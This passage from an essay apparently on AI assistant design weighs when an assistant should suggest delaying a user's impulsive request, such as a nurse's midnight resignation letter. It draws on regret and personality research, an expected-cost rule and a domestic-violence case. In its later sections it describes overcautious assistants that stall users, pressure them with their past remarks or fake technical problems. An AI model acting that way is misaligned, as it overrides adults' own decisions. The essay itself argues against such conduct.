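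Even if he is right, Dana can wait until morning. If leaving would make her happier for the next six months, she loses less than 1 percent of that time by waiting one night. The risk is that she will keep putting it off. After two months, Levitt's participants had made fewer changes than they had predicted, though they had caught up by six months.

### What people regret

Research on regret may seem to favour acting. In *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* (1994), Gilovich and Medvec argued that people regret their actions more in the short term but their inaction more in the long run. In one study, they asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats which they regretted more, something they had done or something they had failed to do. Seventeen chose something they had done when thinking about the past week, but only 5 did when thinking about their whole lives.

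Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, repeated this with 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum. Fifty-eight percent of visitors who thought about the last few days regretted an action more, compared with 51 percent of those who thought about their lives so far. Regret over actions was again less dominant over the longer period, but this time inaction did not dominate lifelong regrets. They suspect that many visitors were too young to have built up such regrets. Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, also found a nearly even split, with 54 percent of people's greatest regrets concerning inaction.

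This suggests that a developer who asks users about their regrets the next morning will hear too much about the letters they sent compared with the ones they didn't, though it doesn't show which choices were mistakes. Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman found in *Varieties of regret* that regret over an action mainly brings "hot" emotions such as anger. Kahneman had argued that long-term regret over inaction is largely wistful, and wistful people probably send fewer complaints.

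People also expect more regret when a bad outcome follows unusual behaviour. In a classic example, Mr Jones almost never gives lifts to hitchhikers and Mr Smith often does. Each picks up a man who robs him. When psychologists asked who would regret it more, 88 percent of people chose Mr Jones. Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman (2020), in *Impact of past behavior normality*, combined 35 experiments and found a standardised difference of 0.60 between reactions to unusual and routine behaviour. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 66 percent chance that a random person who judged an unusual act reacted more strongly than a random person who judged a routine one.

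If Dana resigns and it turns out badly, she may blame herself more because resigning was out of character. But Mr Jones was no more reckless than Mr Smith and had the same bad luck, so the extra regret is no evidence that out-of-character choices go wrong more often. Many of these studies also asked participants about people in stories rather than about their own lives.

### Expecting to stay the same

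An assistant that defaults to a user's earlier wishes also assumes that people will go on wanting what they wanted before. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed over the past ten years or how much they expected to change over the next ten. They compared, for example, what 30-year-olds predicted for their thirties with what 40-year-olds remembered of theirs. At all ages, people remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted.

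Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the result depends on people's memories of change rather than measurements. Quoidbach and colleagues have a partial answer. They looked at 3,808 adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The two tests agreed at 0.52, where 1 means no change. In their own study, people's present personality agreed with their remembered personality at 0.51 and with their predicted one at 0.65. People therefore seem to remember about the right amount of change and predict too little, although the two groups filled in different questionnaires. The gap between remembered and predicted change also appeared in a combined count of changes in five simple facts, including favourite music and best friend, which people should remember fairly well.

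Berreby, on the website Big Think, reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Someone may expect to change a great deal and still have no better guess about her favourite band in ten years than her current one. To deal with this, Quoidbach and colleagues had also asked 1,163 people how much they would change "as a person", without asking for details, and the gap remained. But that version relies entirely on memory, so it doesn't answer Jarrett's objection.

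Some expectations of stability may be correct. The young adults in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* expected their openness and extraversion to stay the same, which fits how these traits tend to develop after adolescence. But in general, people seem to underestimate change. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, found that 887 Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than nearly anything else on a list of 25 characteristics. Long-running surveys of 166,971 people showed that average personality changes about as much as life satisfaction or income, and often more. The participants were judging the population, so the study doesn't show that people are wrong about themselves.

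If the illusion is real, it weakens both Dana's remark in March that she could never imagine leaving nursing and her claim tonight that she will never want to set foot on a ward again. So it gives the assistant a reason not to treat her history as the safe choice, but no reason to hurry. Changes over a decade also have limited relevance to chats that are at most nine months old.

### When to suggest a delay

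An assistant that can't tell an impulse from a change of mind can still compare what each error would cost. It should suggest waiting when

chance of an impulse × loss if the person acts on it × share of impulses the delay would catch > cost of waiting

On the invented figures used earlier, the chance that the fuller version of Dana's message, with the staffing gaps and the savings, came from an impulse was about 57 percent, or roughly 0.6. Suppose losing a job she wanted to keep would be as bad as 20 miserable shifts, and half of such impulses fade by morning. The left side is then 0.6 × 20 × 0.5 = 6. If waiting until eight would be about as bad for her as one miserable shift, the assistant should suggest waiting.

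The assistant knows less about the chance of an impulse than about the other figures, but in this example a rough estimate is enough. With the other figures unchanged, a delay is worth suggesting whenever that chance is above 10 percent (0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1), so the assistant doesn't need to work out whether it is 30 or 80 percent.

Other facts matter much more:

- **The hospital lets staff withdraw a resignation within a week.** The loss may then be 1 instead of 20, and the left side falls to 0.3. The assistant should just write the letter.
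- **Dana must resign within the hour to accept another job.** Waiting would cost her the offer. If missing it is as bad as 20 miserable shifts, and there is a 40 percent chance that she has really decided, the expected cost is 8, which is more than 6.
- **She is in a manic episode that will last for weeks.** One night might catch only 2 percent of such impulses, which brings the left side down to 0.24. It would make more sense to suggest that she call someone who knows her.

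Suggesting a week's wait instead of a night's makes sense only if the added benefit exceeds the added harm. If a week would catch 60 percent of impulses instead of 50, it adds 0.6 × 20 × 0.1 = 1.2 to the expected benefit. But if she has really decided to leave, she works six more miserable shifts, which adds 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 to the expected harm. On these figures, the assistant should suggest waiting a night rather than a week.

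The weak point is that somebody has to choose the numbers. If a developer scores the harm of a lost job at 200 and the harm of an unwanted delay at zero, the assistant will recommend waiting to everyone. Dana knows better than the developer what the job is worth to her and whether there is a deadline, so the assistant should ask her instead of relying on an average.

### When waiting is the danger

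Suppose another user writes at 1 a.m. that her partner has hit her again and is now asleep, and asks for a message telling him she is leaving. The request is sudden, she is frightened, and she has often spoken fondly of him in earlier conversations.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that her request is an impulse, leaving a partner she would rather have stayed with is a loss of 20, and a night's delay would catch half of such impulses. The expected benefit of waiting is 3. Now suppose there is a 2 percent chance that he seriously injures her if she stays the night, and count that injury as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from waiting is 20. Even if her request were certainly an impulse, the expected benefit of waiting would be only 10, so the assistant has no reason to question whether she means it.

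Violence often gets worse when someone tries to leave, and announcing it while he is in the house could be the most dangerous thing she does, so the message shouldn't necessarily go out at once. The assistant should first ask whether she is safe right now, and point her to the emergency services if she isn't. If she is, safety planning comes before any message. She needs a place to go, a person who knows she is coming, money, documents, medicines, and a way out that he won't notice. Specialist domestic-violence services can help her plan this, often by phone at night. If the preparation takes three days, the delay is there to make her safer, not to test whether she has really decided.

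Several things that would help Dana could harm this woman. Her partner might learn what she is planning from a saved draft or a morning reminder on a shared phone. If the assistant quotes her fond remarks about her partner, it argues his case, and she may have written them knowing that he reads her messages. She may also need to know how to delete the conversation, and that deleting it could attract his attention.

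A user at risk of violence may not mention it, and may write only that she has to be gone before he wakes. An assistant should therefore check whether waiting is safe before suggesting it. It shouldn't ask for proof of the danger, because someone who overstates it loses little by receiving information about a helpline.

### Six ways to respond

The assistant has more options than sending Dana's letter or refusing to write it, and it can combine some of them.

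| Response | If she has decided | If it is an impulse |
|---|---|---|
| Write and send the letter | She gets what she asked for | The letter arrives before she can reconsider |
| Ask one question | It takes a few seconds and may annoy her | It helps if her answer brings in something besides the row |
| Write the letter and leave sending to her | She has to click once more | She gets a pause, but can end it immediately |
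| Offer a reversible step, such as a transfer request | She may feel that the assistant wants her to stay | She can act on her anger and keep her job |
| Recall her earlier words | She has to defend a change she owes nobody | They may remind her of a plan, or make her angrier |
| Follow a waiting rule she set when calm | She has to wait, and may no longer want the rule | She gets the protection she asked for |

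The best question is probably "Does this have to go tonight?" It is about a fact, so Dana's anger is less likely to distort her answer than if the assistant asked "Are you sure?" Her answer also tells the assistant what she would lose by waiting, which it needs to know to apply the delay rule, and the question gives someone in danger a chance to say so. The assistant could write the letter before asking, so that she doesn't have to answer to get it.

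For a letter that is hard to take back, leaving it as a draft is a safer default than scheduling it for eight. Suppose 100 people like Dana ask for a letter, 60 on an impulse and 40 after careful thought, and a tenth of each group never look at the message again. Scheduling would send six impulsive letters. Drafts would leave four considered letters unsent, but those four people could still send them on Thursday. Anyone who wants the letter scheduled should still be able to choose that.

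A user's earlier statements are most useful to bring up when they have practical consequences. If the assistant says, "You were going to finish the wound-care certificate in March. Do you want to ask whether you can still take it?", Dana has something to check, whereas "You told me you love this ward" only pressures her to feel as she did before. If she asks what she has said about the job, the assistant should include the bad nights as well as the good ones.

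A waiting rule works best if it names an action and a time. Dana might write, "Don't send anything to my manager between ten at night and eight in the morning." The assistant can follow this without judging her mood, which it would have to do under a rule such as "Stop me when I'm not myself." Dana's rule is similar to the self-binding directives that some people with bipolar disorder write, but much milder. The rule should be in the settings, because ChatGPT has failed to follow instructions in its saved memories.

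The hard part is deciding how Dana can cancel the rule. If she can cancel it instantly, she may do so at 1 a.m., and her only protection is having to pause to cancel it. If a cancellation takes effect the next day, she can't override the rule on impulse, but she also can't override it right away if her manager has just told her to falsify a chart. One compromise is for the rule to stop the assistant from sending anything but leave Dana free to copy the letter into her own email.

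Microsoft's *Pattern 16C*, a design guideline for AI products, recommends telling users when a past action is affecting what the system does now, and offering to keep or undo it. An assistant following this guideline would say "You asked me in March to hold messages like this until eight" and show the user how to change that. Microsoft warns that asking users to reconfirm too often is disruptive. An expiry date on the instruction would also help, since people may underestimate how much they will change. A controlling partner could set such an instruction on someone else's account, so it must never block a call for help.

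### An assistant that only asks questions

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that asks many questions instead of one. The 128 participants were facing a big decision, such as whether to quit a job or get divorced. Each person first wrote down their thoughts alone, then answered the chatbot's questions for at least ten turns. The chatbot gave no advice.

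Half of the participants talked to a chatbot given simple instructions to broaden and deepen their thinking. The rest talked to one that used the same language model but also sorted their thoughts into three types: feelings and values, outside facts and constraints, and past experience. It gave each type one point for every thought and one for every supporting detail. If Dana gave three thoughts about staffing with two details each, one about feeling humiliated, and none about earlier jobs, the scores would be 9, 1 and 0. The chatbot could then ask about her earlier jobs or ask her to say more about feeling humiliated.

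Seventy-two percent of those who used the chatbot with the tally agreed that its questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44 percent of those who used the simpler chatbot. The two groups were about equally likely to say that the questions helped them elaborate (72 and 79 percent). The simpler chatbot drew people towards analytical language, even if they had started out writing mostly about feelings or experiences. This is similar to what happened with the students who chose worse posters after explaining their tastes, because a request for reasons can favour whatever is easiest to argue. However, the researchers measured thinking styles by counting words, which is crude.

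The study did not ask anyone to reach a decision, so it can't show whether the questions led to better decisions. Participants typically rated the clarity of their decision at 4 out of 5 before they began, and nothing suggests that they were in a hot state. Ten complained that the chatbot only asked questions or said they had wanted advice too. Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest letting users switch between questions and advice, and they call for more research before anyone uses such a system with vulnerable people or in a crisis.

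Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, agrees that talking to an AI can prompt useful reflection, much as talking to a friend can. It can help even when neither option is better and the two aren't exactly equal, because the person may need to commit to one rather than find out more. But Villiger argues that an AI can't tell anyone the value of a transformative choice. He also assumes a rational user and an unbiased AI, which leaves out much of what makes Dana's case hard.

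Asking Dana ten questions at 1 a.m. before giving her the letter would amount to an interrogation, though a long reflective conversation might suit her on a quiet Sunday.

### The case against interfering

Dana is an adult, and she doesn't have to prove to a piece of software that she means what she says. She asked for a letter that she could type herself in a word processor without any questions about how she feels. English law presumes that she can make her own decisions, and the assistant can't show otherwise with a guess about her mood based on a partial record.

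The user may not be better off without her impulses, either. Some people decide quickly and like living that way. Others, like Arpaly's chemistry student, act well only when they stop deliberating. Some users would probably also have to explain themselves more than others. People who swear, write bluntly in a second language or have mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis could face more questions than people who make equally rash requests politely.

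To judge Dana's moods better, the assistant would have to watch her more closely. It would have to notice when she sleeps, whether she has been drinking, and how tonight's typing differs from last week's. To learn how often her outbursts pass, it would have to keep a record of every one, including those she would like to forget. A hacker, a jealous partner or her employer's lawyer might read that record.

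Quoting Dana's past remarks to her puts pressure on her, even if the assistant does it gently. When she said she liked her ward, she was planning a rota, not giving evidence. The assistant can search nine months of her remarks in a second and choose which to repeat, while she has to answer from memory, late at night. Villiger, drawing on work by Sharadin, similarly warns that a film recommendation system can improve its predictions by showing people the same kind of film until they come to like it. An assistant that keeps reminding Dana that she is a contented nurse could turn her into one.

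A friend who tells her to sleep on it knows her and has to live with her reaction, whereas a company applies one policy to millions of strangers and may prefer delay because it leads to fewer embarrassing stories.

The usual reply is that a suggestion isn't an obstacle, because Dana can ignore it. That is true, but about three quarters of the people in the British study said they had followed a chatbot's advice, which weakens the reply. Another reply is that the assistant has already changed the situation, because Dana would once have had to find the words herself, and her anger might have cooled while she did. But email also made angry messages faster to send, and few people want their email program to ask about their feelings.

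A stronger reply appeals to what Dana has asked for. If she set a waiting rule in March, following it respects her choice. But this doesn't justify the assistant in acting on its own guesses about her.

The objection correctly rules out demanding reasons before writing the letter, repeating a suggestion that Dana has already dismissed, and secretly writing a weaker letter. It has less force against a single open remark about the letter, such as "This can wait until eight if you'd like." Unlike "You seem upset. Do you really mean this?", that remark makes no claim about her state of mind. It also requires no surveillance, because when waiting does little harm and the possible loss is large, the delay rule gives the same answer for almost any chance that she is acting on impulse.

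### Advising and acting

If an assistant only writes text, Dana still has to open her email, paste in the letter and send it. An assistant that can use her email account may do this for her, so if it misunderstands what she wants, it could send her manager a letter she didn't want to send.

This justifies taking more care over sending a message than over writing one, and the assistant can take the same care with every user. Before sending any message that would be hard to take back, it could show the user the final text and the recipient, whether the user is furious or cheerful. This confirmation also catches a wrong address or a wrong leaving date. Because everyone would see it, Dana wouldn't have to wonder whether her tone had triggered it.

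"Send it at once" is still an instruction, but she gave it before she had seen the letter. If she reads the letter and confirms, an assistant with permission to send her email should send it, unless she has set a rule against that. The assistant may mention once that she could wait, but pretending to have a technical problem or repeatedly asking for confirmation goes beyond advice and makes the decision for her.

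An assistant may also be acting for someone over a longer period. Suppose Dana tells it on Wednesday night to resign for her, cancel her professional registration and give notice on her flat. It could send the resignation when she confirms it and ask her to confirm the other two the next day, since neither has to happen that night. If she changes her mind on Thursday about leaving nursing, she will still have her registration and her flat.
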